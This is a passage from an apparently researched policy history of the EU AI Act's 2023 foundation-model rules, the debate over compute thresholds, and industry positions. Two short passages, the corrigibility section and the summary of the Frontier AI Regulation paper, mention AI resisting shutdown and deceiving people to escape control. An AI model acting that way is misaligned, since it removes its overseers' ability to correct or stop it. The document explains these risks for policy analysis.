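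The MEPs "took note" of FLI's pause letter and shared "some of the concerns", but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", which they did not identify. They said they agreed with its "core message", which they described as the need for "significant political attention". This generous paraphrase left out the letter's central demand, a six-month pause, and let the MEPs use the publicity around the letter without supporting a pause.

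The MEPs did share some of FLI's concern. They warned that inaction could widen the gap between AI development and "our ability to steer it", and they asked companies to "maintain control over the evolution" of their AI. This was close to the argument about losing control of AI, but in milder language. They did not mention extinction, compute or systemic risk.

The phrase "very powerful" appears seven times, counting the title. The rapporteurs' definition was not limited to very powerful models. A modest model trained on broad data could meet it as easily as GPT-4, so the MEPs were expressing concern about a few exceptional models while working on rules for a much larger group.

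They also wanted European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to call a world summit to agree on principles for controlling very powerful AI. They asked democratic countries to consider how to oversee such AI and urged other countries, including non-democratic ones, to show restraint. These requests required diplomacy and could not be met through the AI Act.

### From the letter to the deal

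The core of the rules was already a month old when MEPs added to it between the letter of 17 April and the political deal of 27 April. Coulter and Mukherjee, who interviewed four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks, described a small group of politicians working out the new rules "over just 11 days", which is accurate only for those additions.

The main addition concerned copyright. On the day of the letter, Tudorache and Benifei proposed that companies disclose the copyrighted material used to train generative AI. Voss wanted companies to ask rights holders for permission first, but his colleagues rejected this as too restrictive. Disclosure was a compromise, because some committee members had at first wanted to ban training on copyrighted material altogether, according to a source cited in *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI* (Mukherjee, Foo and Coulter, 2023).

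Negotiators had planned to confirm an agreement on 19 April, but the meeting turned into a technical discussion of general-purpose AI. According to Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023), this led them to postpone the committee vote of 26 April. A revised text, circulated on 20 April, treated foundation models separately from other general-purpose AI and gave them the stricter rules. It used the March definition for foundation models, but changed "AI system" to "AI model". The drafters redefined a "general purpose AI system" as one usable in many applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed", according to Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*.

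This change went against part of the advice from AI Now, which had warned a week earlier against a law built around ChatGPT. It let the drafters put heavier duties on the developers of large models without applying those duties to every flexible piece of software.

The groups reached their deal on 27 April. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes bargaining until the last moment, mostly over other parts of the law. For example, the centre-right accepted tighter limits on biometric identification in exchange for dropping a proposed ban on general monitoring of private messages. MEPs confirmed the stricter obligations for foundation models and made only one significant late change, a requirement that developers design generative models in line with EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

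The compromise no longer listed text generators as high-risk. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who followed the act for Renew, called it "innovation-friendly" for that reason and said it set requirements for transparency and quality instead. Tudorache told Reuters he was "positively surprised" at how easily the groups had agreed on these models.

Under the deal, all groups had to support the compromise and could not table alternatives, although the EPP kept a partial exception for biometrics. After 27 April, anyone who wanted to change the foundation-model rules therefore had to do it during technical editing or wait for the trilogue. The editing produced some last-minute changes, according to Digital Watch's *EU Parliament finalises text of AI Act ahead of key committee vote* (2023).

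### The votes

The two lead committees adopted the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. Tudorache called it "very likely the most important piece of legislation of this term", as quoted in Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The committees tabled their report on 22 May.

The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on 30 May, between the committee vote and the plenary. On 14 June the full Parliament adopted the text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the text had not changed since the committee version, so the statement had no effect on the Parliament's wording. It had no obvious effect on the size of the majority either. Of the members who voted or abstained, about 82% were in favour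 in committee in May and about 80% in plenary in June.

Tudorache then asked for the file to go back to the committees for negotiations with the Council, according to the minutes in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The Parliament agreed, which gave the two rapporteurs their mandate.

### What the pause letter could have changed

Judging by the dates, the pause letter played a smaller role than its fame would suggest. When it appeared, the rapporteurs had already decided to put duties on developers and proposed outside audits, which FLI also wanted. The later additions do not much resemble FLI's demands. The copyright rule is closer to the 31 March call by Timnit Gebru and her co-authors for companies to disclose their training data. Even for that rule, there were more direct causes. Coulter and Mukherjee mention a lawsuit by the picture agency Getty Images over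 the image generator Stable Diffusion, and criticism of OpenAI for keeping its training data secret.

The letter may still have helped produce agreement, since twelve negotiators felt they had to answer it and settled the text within days of doing so. But ChatGPT could explain the same urgency. The headline of Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* attributes the postponed vote to the new systems, and Tudorache changed his mind between February and mid-March, when ChatGPT was already prominent and the pause letter did not yet exist.

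The same people could still have influenced the draft through other channels. Stuart Russell, one of the researchers FLI consulted on the pause letter, spoke at a European Parliament event on 7 March, according to MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date*. That was a week before the rapporteurs presented their first proposed duties. FLI had also been lobbying on general-purpose AI since 2021. Private meetings and draft amendments leave fewer public dates than open letters do, so comparing dates will tend to miss them.

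### Were the rules written in haste?

Zenner, an insider in the Parliament's negotiations, wrote in a mid-2023 essay that the foundation-model article, numbered 28b, came from "a first brainstorming at the end of the political negotiations". He called it a "swiftly drafted and fragile political compromise". He was arguing for a narrower version at the time, which gave him a reason to present the existing one as unfinished. But he also defended the article's main idea, and his account fits the dates.

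Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the original proposal at the Commission, was harsher in September 2025. "Under the influence of alarmism and time pressure solid laws are not created," he told the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, a Swiss newspaper, as quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. In his account, the sudden arrival of ChatGPT created "enormous time pressure" and fed "apocalyptic scenarios", including those in the pause letter, and lawmakers then added a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished law when they could have started a separate, more careful process. Mazzini now doubts whether the EU should regulate AI technology as such, and would have preferred to close specific legal gaps.

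Erixon, in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, agreed with Mazzini's criticisms and said he had been hearing them for four or five years. If so, some of them predate ChatGPT, so they cannot all be about the rush that followed its release. Silicon Continent, which is hostile to the Act, also noted that many provisions it disliked, such as the high-risk categories, came before the rush.

Part of Mazzini's case also concerns a later stage. He pointed to the approaching end of the Parliament's and Commission's terms in spring 2024, when "everyone was keen to pass a law fast". Silicon Continent's account also cites a speech by von der Leyen warning of extinction, but she gave it in September 2023, three months after the Parliament's vote. The speech and the approaching end of the terms could both have affected the trilogue. Tudorache's change of plan is better evidence of haste in spring 2023.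 In February he did not intend to cover generative AI in depth, but by the end of April he had a deal on it. In slides from August 2025, Mazzini (2025) presented the regulation of foundation models as one of several ways the Parliament had broadened and tightened the Commission's draft.

Risto Uuk of FLI answered this kind of criticism in July 2026, rejecting the "tidy story" that ChatGPT had blindsided the negotiators. FLI and others had pointed out the gap in the August 2021 consultation, he wrote, and the Council had worked on it under two presidencies before the chatbot came out. In his view, the legislative process had adapted as the technology changed. In March 2023, Meyer had written that the drawn-out process could "prove beneficial".

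Uuk has an interest in this version, since his organisation gave some of the warnings. He is right that the problem was foreseen, and the rapporteurs' refusal in April 2022 to exclude general-purpose AI supports him. But this does not answer Mazzini and Zenner's complaint about how little time went into the solution. In the twenty months between FLI's first warning and the deal of April 2023, the Parliament's negotiators spent about six weeks on specific duties for developers. Zenner expected difficulties for whoever had to apply the article, which he wrote lacked "detail and clarity" and would depend heavily on technical standards, benchmarks and Commission guidelines.

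## What the Parliament's June 2023 text required of foundation models

The European Parliament (2024) later published the adopted text in the EU's Official Journal, so readers can check Zenner's complaint about missing detail. MEPs made 771 amendments to the Commission's proposal. One added Article 28b, which set out in roughly 600 words what the provider of a foundation model had to do. Others defined "foundation model", gave a new AI Office its tasks and divided the work between model developers and the companies that build on their models.

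### Which models the text covered

The definition of a foundation model kept the three conditions from March: training on broad data at scale, generality of output and adaptability to a wide range of tasks. None set a numerical threshold, so somebody would have had to decide later how much data counted as "at scale".

A recital excluded models that were designed for a narrower set of applications and could not be adapted to a wide range of tasks, on the grounds that they are easier to interpret and therefore more predictable. This reasoning is doubtful, because narrow models can also fail unpredictably, as the brain-tumour detector did on another centre's scans.

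Article 28b applied whether the provider distributed the model on its own, inside a product, as an online service or under an open-source licence. MEPs exempted most free and open-source AI components from the Act, but not foundation models. Unlike the French presidency's 2022 draft, Article 28b had no exemption for small companies.

Providers had to comply before they put a model on the market or into service. A separate clause exempted research, testing and development before that point, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A company that trained a powerful model and kept it in the laboratory therefore had no duties under Article 28b. The article did not address the pause advocates' fear that danger might arise during training.

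### The seven basic duties

A foundation model provider had to show that, before and throughout development, it had identified, reduced and mitigated "reasonably foreseeable risks" to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and to democracy, the rule of law and the environment. It had to use appropriate methods, such as involving independent experts, and then document any risks it could not mitigate.

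The words "such as" weakened this duty. The external audits of the March proposals had become one example of a suitable method, so a provider could argue that its own tests were enough. A recital explained that expertise in checking these models was lacking and that external auditing methods were "still under development". In the meantime, it pointed to the industry's own methods, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

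Article 28b also set no limit on acceptable risk. For high-risk systems, the Parliament's text required providers to reduce the remaining risk until they could reasonably judge it acceptable. A foundation model provider had to document the risks it could not fix and could then release the model, unless an authority decided that the model fell short of the "appropriate" level of safety required by another duty.

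**Data.** Providers could use only datasets that had gone through appropriate data governance. In particular, they had to check whether the sources were suitable, look for possible biases and mitigate them.

The text required foundation models to have appropriate levels of "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout their life cycle. Providers had to assess these levels through methods such as evaluation with independent experts, documented analysis and extensive testing.

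Corrigibility is the least familiar word on this list. In AI safety research, a corrigible system is one that lets people correct it, retrain it or switch it off. Researchers worry that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not reach the goal once it was off. In everyday English, though, "corrigible" only means "able to be corrected".

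MEPs did not define the word. They used it again in Article 7, among the factors for the Commission to consider before changing the high-risk list. It appears there beside "control" and "reliability", and the factors also include a human's ability to override a harmful decision. Both meanings fit that context. An engineer trying to comply would have had to guess whether to demonstrate a working shutdown procedure or a process for fixing bugs.

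Providers had to use the applicable standards to reduce energy use, resource use and waste, but only after those standards were published. They also had to design models so that their energy and resource consumption could be measured and logged. It is unclear from the drafting whether this second requirement also applied only after the standards were published.

**Documentation.** Foundation model providers had to write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions so that downstream providers could meet their own obligations. Foundation model providers also had to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years.

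Providers had to set up an internal quality management system to ensure and document compliance. The article let them experiment with how they met this requirement, an unusual concession in a law modelled on product safety.

**Registration.** Providers had to enter each model in a public EU database. The entry covered:

- the sources of the training data;
- the model's capabilities, limitations and foreseeable risks;
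- the measures taken against those risks, and an explanation of why any others could not be mitigated;
- the computing power and time used for training;
- results on benchmarks and in internal and external tests.

The list of required information mistakenly cites the point of Article 28b on documentation. The article that set up the database mentions only high-risk systems. Both errors are consistent with Zenner's description of a quickly drafted compromise.

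### Extra duties for generative models

Article 28b added three duties for providers of foundation models used in systems that generate text, images, audio or video. These duties also applied to companies that adapted someone else's foundation model into such a system.

Providers of generative foundation models had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system. They had to train and design the model with adequate safeguards against producing content that breaks EU law, without harming freedom of expression. They also had to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data.

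The text did not fully define what each duty required. For example, MEPs did not specify whether a sufficiently detailed summary had to list individual works or could just name a few large collections of web pages. The duty on illegal content did set a standard, the "generally-acknowledged state of the art", so a provider did not have to prevent every unlawful output.

### The AI Office and "large training runs"

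The Parliament's text would have made the AI Office an independent EU body in Brussels, with a management board of national authorities. The office would have monitored foundation models and held regular talks with their developers. In the final Act, the AI Office is part of the Commission.

Another of its tasks concerned training compute. MEPs defined "large training runs" as the production of "a powerful AI model" using computing resources "above a very high threshold". They left the threshold to the AI Office, which had to

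- issue guidelines on the thresholds and update them periodically;
- record and monitor known large training runs;
- report every year on the development, spread and use of foundation models, with policy options for dealing with their risks.

The Parliament's June 2023 text contained an early form of compute-based oversight. A public body would have set a compute threshold to identify the largest models and then monitored them. Part of the idea therefore appeared earlier than *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* suggests.

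The compute threshold was still open. A training run of 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP would have counted as large under a threshold of 10^24 but not under one of 10^25, and the phrase "very high" gives no basis for choosing between them.

Crossing the threshold also had no consequences for the provider, who faced no extra tests and no duty to tell the AI Office that training had begun. The Office could record only "known" runs. Its most reliable source would have been the public database, where providers entered their compute just before release, after training was over. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had gone much further in April, asking for a risk assessment before a developer got the compute.

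Enforcement was up to national authorities, which could fine the provider of a foundation model up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. The AI Office could not impose fines, but the Commission had to consider after two years whether the Office needed stronger powers.

### GPT-4 in a city's recruitment tool

Suppose a small software firm uses GPT-4 to build a tool that ranks job applications, and a city buys the tool to hire bus drivers. Under the 2021 proposal, the firm alone would have had the provider's duties. The Parliament's text divided the work as follows.

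As the provider of GPT-4, a foundation model, OpenAI would have had to meet all the duties in Article 28b, including those for generative models, before offering it in the EU. A disclaimer against use in recruitment would not have removed these duties, because Article 28b had no equivalent of the Council's exemption for developers who ruled out high-risk uses.

OpenAI would also have had to help the firm, under a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other assistance it would provide. Because OpenAI runs GPT-4 on its own servers and sells access to it, a recital called for this cooperation to last as long as the service did. OpenAI could have avoided that by handing over the model with extensive information about it, or by restricting the service so that the firm could comply without further help.

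MEPs expected small firms to have little bargaining power against a company like OpenAI, so a separate article made unfair contract terms non-binding when a larger company imposed them on a small one. OpenAI could not, for instance, exclude its liability for gross negligence or reserve the sole right to decide whether its documentation matched the contract.

**The software firm** is the provider of the recruitment tool. Tools for screening applications were on the high-risk list, but the Parliament had added the condition that a listed system must also pose a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights (or, for some infrastructure, to the environment). A firm that thought its tool posed no such risk could notify the authority, which had three months to object, but the firm would have had trouble making that case for a tool that decides who gets an interview.

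The firm would therefore have had all the high-risk duties, including risk management, data governance, documentation and a conformity assessment. It would also have had to register the tool and name the foundation model inside it. If researchers had later found a fault in GPT-4, anyone could have searched the database for high-risk products that used the model.

The city is the deployer, the Parliament's word for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Before using the tool, the text required it to consult workers' representatives and assess the effects on fundamental rights, including harm to marginalised groups. It also had to notify the national authority and give bodies representing the people affected six weeks to respond. If it could not draw up a detailed plan to reduce the harm, it was not allowed to use the tool.

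Once the tool was running, trained staff had to oversee it, and the city had to keep its logs for at least six months. As a public authority, the city also had to register its use of the tool and publish a summary of its assessment.

The applicant would have had a right to know that the city was using a high-risk system. If rejected, the applicant could have asked the city for a clear explanation of the tool's role, the main parameters of the decision and the input data. To answer, the city would have needed help from the software firm, which would have needed help from OpenAI. If OpenAI could not explain why GPT-4 ranked one CV above another, the right to an explanation would have been of little use to the applicant, however complete the documentation was.

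The fines did not match this division of work well. A firm that broke the data rules for high-risk systems risked up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, twice the maximum for a foundation model's provider. In theory, a firm with a turnover of €5 million could face a €20 million fine over biased data, the same maximum as for a model developer with a turnover of €1 billion. Authorities had to consider an offender's size and degree of responsibility, which would have reduced the disparity in practice.

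The text may have left a gap if the city bought no tool and an employee just pasted CVs into ChatGPT. A user became the provider of a high-risk system by making a "substantial modification" that turned a general-purpose system into a high-risk one. Typing a request does not obviously modify ChatGPT, so the city might not have had a provider's duties. OpenAI would still have had its duties under Article 28b.

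### Stanford grades the providers

The day after the vote, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, which tested how far ten companies and research groups already met the new requirements. The four researchers worked at Stanford University, and the MEPs had closely followed Stanford's definition of a foundation model.

They found 22 requirements for foundation models in the text and selected the 12 that they could judge from public information. Three were about data, two about computing resources, four about the model itself and three about its deployment. They wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each requirement, so a perfect score was 48. Two of them graded every provider separately and agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The whole team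 then settled the final scores.

The open-source model BLOOM, from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, came first with 36 points. Tech Brew (2023) reported 27 points for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. AI21 Labs, the German firm Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each scored less than a quarter of the possible points.

Most providers did badly on copyrighted data, energy use, risk mitigation, and evaluation and testing. Few disclosed anything about the copyright status of their training data. Many listed risks, but relatively few described what they had done about them or how well it had worked. The Parliament's text required providers to explain why they could not mitigate the risks that remained, but none did. Klyman told Axios that as a result "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are" (*Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*,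 2023).

Open and closed models fell short on different requirements, because publishing a model makes it easier to inspect how it was made but harder to monitor how it is used. EleutherAI's openly released model earned 19 of the 20 points for data and computing resources, while PaLM 2, which Google kept under its own control, earned 11 of the 12 for deployment.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that providers could comply. A company that matched the better of OpenAI's and BigScience's scores on every requirement would have reached 42 points. This combined score is limited evidence for their conclusion, because the two scored well partly for opposite reasons. OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's training compute, hardware or data, citing competition and safety. To reach 42 points, it would have had to disclose this information, which depended more on commercial willingness than on technical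 ability.

The scores are good evidence of what companies disclosed in June 2023, but not of how safe their models were. The researchers left out several of the most substantive requirements because they could not judge them from outside, and they warned that full compliance would be harder than their scores suggested. They also had to invent the grading scales, because the text did not explain how to measure compliance. This supports Zenner's criticism, since even experts who welcomed the rules could not apply them without adding detail of their own.

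The study's researchers also "extensively engaged with EU legislators" over the following months, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024).

### What the text left out

Article 28b had no size threshold and no separate tier for the most capable models. A university with a small language model would have had the same duties as OpenAI with GPT-4 if both models met the definition. A recital called for "proportionate" requirements, and authorities could have relied on the word "appropriate" to expect more from a larger provider, but nothing required them to. Critics soon attacked the definition as too broad.

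Bommasani and colleagues suggested a limited kind of tier, in which only "the most influential" providers would also have to report how people use their models, for example for medical advice or legal documents. Their precedent was the Digital Services Act, an EU law with special rules for very large online platforms. The tier was based on a company's influence, not on how dangerous its models might become, and was meant to spare smaller companies the burden.

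The text also did not require the provider of a foundation model to report serious incidents, such as a death, unless the model was part of a high-risk system that the provider supplied itself. Providers and users of high-risk systems had to report such incidents within 72 hours.

Neither Article 28b nor its recitals mention catastrophe, extinction or mass death. Such a disaster would presumably have counted as a risk to health and safety, but providers had to deal only with "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and experts disagreed about whether catastrophe was foreseeable. The closest language is in two phrases elsewhere in the text, and MEPs attached no duties to either. One recital refers to new risks from "delegating control to AI systems", especially those that can evolve after deployment. The AI Office could also give opinions on "emerging systemic threats", which were listed in the same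 item as European competitiveness and digital skills.

### Which expert arguments the clauses resemble

The table compares the main clauses with the expert arguments published before the vote. A match is strong if the wording or the stated reason is the same, and weaker if the idea had another likely source.

| Clause | Closest expert argument | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a foundation model | Stanford's definition | Strong: almost the same words |
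| Documentation and help for downstream firms | Small firms cannot inspect or repair a model (ALLAI, FLI, AI Now) | Strong: a recital gives the same reason |
| Risk assessment with independent experts | Compulsory outside audits (FLI) | Moderate: MEPs made outside experts optional |
| Checks on data sources and bias | Faults in a model pass into products built on it (AI Now) | Moderate: high-risk systems already had similar rules |
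| Corrigibility | People must keep the ability to correct and stop AI (safety researchers) | Moderate: a distinctive word without a definition |
| Energy use | Measuring the energy cost of training (computer scientists) | Weak: EU climate policy is a likelier source |
| Quality management | None | None: a standard part of product-safety law |
| Registration | A public register (FLI) and open information on training data (Gebru and co-authors) | Moderate: the draft already had a database |
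| Telling people that they face an AI | Labels for synthetic media (Gebru and co-authors, FLI) | Weak: the Commission had proposed a similar duty in 2021 |
| Safeguards against illegal content | Harmful output needs a fix in the model itself (AI Now) | Moderate: the same remedy, but limited to unlawful content |
| Summary of copyrighted data | Disclosure of training data (Gebru and co-authors) | Weak: the dispute over copyright is a more direct cause |
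| Tracking large training runs | Governments should track large amounts of compute (FLI) | Strong in idea, weak in effect |

The Parliament's text most clearly reflects the argument about fairness between companies. In a recital, MEPs justified the rules by citing the downstream provider's "lack of control over the foundation model's development", the resulting imbalance of power and the need for "a fair sharing of responsibilities". ALLAI, FLI and AI Now had made this case before the vote. The Council of the European Union later wrote in a negotiating note that the Parliament's article and its own both aimed to distribute responsibilities "more fairly" along the chain.

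People worried about catastrophic risk could point to corrigibility and the large training runs. It is unclear whether MEPs added corrigibility before or after the pause letter. Meyer's summary of the March proposals does not mention it, but a journalist's summary may have left it out.

The clause on training runs is closer to a specific proposal. FLI published its proposal for compute controls about two weeks before the political groups reached their deal, so it could have influenced the clause. But OpenAI had already suggested something similar, so MEPs could have got the idea without FLI's paper.

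## From equal duties to a tier for the most capable models, June to early November 2023

By October 2023 the negotiators were discussing whether to replace the equal duties in Article 28b with lighter duties for most models and heavier ones for a few. Over the summer, people worried about competition had asked for something like this to spare small developers, and safety researchers had asked for it to get stricter rules for the most capable models.

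### Why equal duties lost support

In *A law for foundation models*, Kai Zenner, who had worked on the Parliament's text, called the scope of Article 28b its "biggest problem". He agreed with critics that the definition of a foundation model was too broad. Training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and a company with that much to spend could also afford lawyers and auditors, while a challenger would have the same compliance work and far less money. Zenner concluded that equal duties would strengthen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

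MEPs had justified the article as a way to protect small firms that build on other companies' models. It did not help small firms that trained their own models, and those firms now complained.

Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, releases open models, which let anyone download the parameters that determine how they work. In *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*, written after a summer of talks with EU institutions, the company objected to a "one size fits all" approach. Under that approach, a researcher who slightly improved an existing model and shared the result would have the same duties as a corporation releasing a powerful new one. The company thought a large compliance department might cope with those duties, but the independent developers who contribute to thousands of open models would not.

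It also found that the text contradicted itself. According to a recital, sharing open-source components in a public repository did not count as placing them on the market. But the binding article on open source excluded foundation models from its exemption, so a hobbyist could not tell whether Article 28b applied when they uploaded one.

Stability AI's complaint about the definition was weaker. The company said the wording covered programs that detect harmful content or forecast sales, but such programs hardly meet the condition of "generality of output".

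The company proposed three tests for deciding who had to comply: whether the model was capable and versatile enough to be covered, whether someone had released it commercially or for use in a high-risk system, and whether it was actually used, or meant for use, in such a system. Only open models that met all three tests would have the full duties, and high-risk products could use only models that complied. This would have protected people from a bad recruitment tool, but it would have done little about criminals who downloaded a model, because they would not have their products certified.

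### Zenner's "systemic foundation models"

Zenner took his solution from the Digital Services Act. Under that law, the Commission designates platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, as "very large", and they then have extra duties. The Stanford researchers had cited this precedent in June, but only for one reporting duty. Zenner wanted all of Article 28b to work this way and apply only to "systemic foundation models".

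He suggested four kinds of evidence for identifying them:

- the money invested in the model;
- the compute used to train its final version, in FLOP;
- its capabilities, such as how many tasks it can do without further training and how easily it learns new ones;
- its reach, measured by downloads or by how often other software calls on it.

The Commission could check investment and compute before a model went on sale, but would have to wait for figures on reach. Zenner presumed that investment and compute would predict a model's later importance and its developer's ability to pay for compliance. He set no thresholds and acknowledged that nobody had yet established criteria or benchmarks for the purpose.

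The Commission would draw up the list with the AI Office and revise it regularly. A downstream firm that adapted a listed model would not have to meet Article 28b for its own version. The list could include open-source models only if they had a commercial background and strong financial support from companies. Developers of unlisted models would only have to share information with their customers, and the open-source community would be exempt from that requirement.

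The Commission could also remove a model from the list if it had lost its status "in relative terms". This would keep the list short as the technology improved. But the safety duties could stop applying to a model because competitors had overtaken it, even though it was no less dangerous than the year before.

### "Systemic" and "catastrophic"

That rule makes sense only if "systemic" describes a model's place in the economy. Zenner chose the word to single out models that were both highly capable and "systemically relevant". If thousands of products run on one model, a bias or security flaw in it spreads to all of them. Each harm may be modest, such as an unfair job rejection.

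Catastrophic risk depends on how bad the worst outcome could be, regardless of how many people use the model. A model that helped one person start a pandemic would pose a catastrophic risk even if only a hundred people had access to it. If half of Europe's employers used a model to sort job applications, the risk would be systemic without threatening anyone's life.

Zenner wanted to keep AGI out of the AI Act, but he did not entirely separate the two meanings of "systemic risk". He asked whether increasingly capable models posed "such a systemic risk" that outside experts should audit them before release, and he described biological viruses as a "global systemic risk". In both cases, the danger could come from what the model or virus can do, before it has spread.

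The final Act kept this double meaning. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, points out that a model can qualify through its size, impact and reach as well as through its capabilities. It also quotes a recital that lists bias, disinformation and loss of privacy among the risks, so "systemic" covers more than catastrophic risks.

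### "Frontier AI Regulation"

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the safety case for a separate tier. Its 24 co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and think-tank researchers. They wanted special rules for "frontier" models, which they defined as highly capable foundation models whose capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon and deceiving people to escape human control.

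They did not think any general model of the time had reached that point, but they worried that a developer might not notice when one did. A language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, so developers can forecast it fairly well. It is harder to forecast which skills a new model will have. Researchers had seen models improve suddenly at unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and doing a form of arithmetic.

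Testing solves only part of this problem, because nobody can test a general model on every possible task. A model's abilities can also grow after release. Customers retrain models on specialist data or connect them to search engines and other tools, and users had found that just asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers.

Some researchers consider the sudden jumps a "mirage" caused by all-or-nothing scoring. If a test gives no credit for an almost correct sum, steady progress looks like a leap. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. They added that nobody knows in advance which gradual score would predict the real outcome. This is a good answer for a regulator, because a smooth curve found afterwards gives no warning. The answer would be weaker if forecasting improved, and they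 called for research to improve it.

Their argument gave the EU a second reason to look beyond its list of high-risk uses. Rules for employers or hospitals do not restrain criminals, and models can spread quickly. Meta gave researchers controlled access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it on several websites.

### Where 10^26 came from

If the danger might arise during training, a regulator has to know beforehand which training runs to watch. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it is trained, but its developer has already planned how much compute to use. Anderljung and colleagues therefore described "one simple approach", which was to assume that any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP, might have dangerous capabilities.

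They liked this test because it was objective and could be applied before training began. Compute is also expensive, so a company that crossed the threshold could probably afford to comply. They estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost about $100 million or more in compute alone. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^14 operations a second would need more than three years to do that much computation.

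According to a footnote, the figure was perhaps more compute than any developer had used so far, so it marked off the next generation of models. It was not based on any measurement of danger. The researchers said that they had no "definite recommendation" and listed problems with the idea. Better algorithms would let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, so the threshold might have to fall over time. Someone could also take an open model just below the threshold and train it further. The researchers suggested minimal rules for releasing open models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute.

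They wanted a clear exemption below the compute threshold so that small and academic developers would not have to worry about the rules. The threshold could address both Zenner's concern about competition and their own about safety, which helps explain why it appealed to people who disagreed about the dangers of AI.

Anderljung and colleagues were thinking mainly of the United States. They cited the Parliament's draft but avoided the term "general-purpose AI" to prevent confusion with the EU's category. Even so, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits them with suggesting an exact threshold for dangerous capabilities and says the EU adopted their "simple" approach.

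One documented route into the European debate was *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023), which proposed wording for the trilogue on behalf of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation that works on catastrophic risks. Bas defined a frontier model as one that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety", nearly word for word the definition of Anderljung and colleagues, whom he cited. He proposed a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of their example. By his count, seven existing models already exceeded it, so his rules would have applied at once.

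Bas also wanted to build on the Parliament's clause about "large training runs" by attaching duties to its thresholds. He borrowed the competition argument, writing that tiers would ease the burden on smaller developers and that a narrower scope could justify stricter duties for those still covered. Those duties included compulsory tests by independent auditors, with no exemption for open models.

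### The American order

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used the same figure. Companies had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that applied until the Secretary of Commerce set more precise technical conditions (Federal Register, 2023). They did not need permission to train or release such a model.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the limit was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A specialised model can be dangerous in biology with much less compute than a chatbot needs. Anderljung and colleagues had left such narrow models to other rules.

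Companies also had to report computing clusters with very fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would pass 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

The order gave no source for its numbers. Since it came less than four months after the paper, the match suggests that the paper influenced it, but officials could also have looked at the largest known training runs and picked the next power of ten. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

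### What the companies asked for

Microsoft set out its position in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) on 11 September, before the talks turned to tiers. It preferred the Parliament's approach to the Council's, which it said would treat every general system as high-risk, but it asked for much weaker duties. Providers would deal with "identified" risks instead of "reasonably foreseeable" ones, and they would not have to publish a summary of copyrighted training data. The first change would have rewarded providers for not looking for risks, since they would have had to deal only with the ones they found.

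Microsoft also wanted to delete the references to independent experts, because there were too few to examine every foundation model. Yet it had already promised to let such experts audit its own new and highly capable models. A rule limited to new and highly capable models would have met most of this objection. For models that nobody deployed commercially, the company proposed dropping the duties on testing, energy, quality management, registration and record-keeping.

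By October the Spanish presidency of the Council had circulated its options for tiers, and Google responded in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. Google opposed using compute, user numbers or the amount of training data as criteria. It argued that two developers could use equal compute while only one checked its data and tested for safety, so their models would not be equally risky.

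That is true, but the tier was meant to decide whose safety work the authorities should examine, not to grade that work in advance. Google conceded that, for the time being, larger models were more capable than smaller ones with the same design, training method and data. Its objection to using user numbers was more convincing, because a few officials relying on a model in a critical sector could do more damage than millions of people using one for trivial tasks, and nobody can count a model's users before its release.

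Google wanted regulators to test what models actually do, as crash tests do for cars. It acknowledged that such tests were "not commonly established or defined". It wanted the details, including which models the rules would cover, to go into voluntary codes developed by experts and companies. In practice, the heavier tier would have had no binding boundary until the industry had helped define which models it covered.

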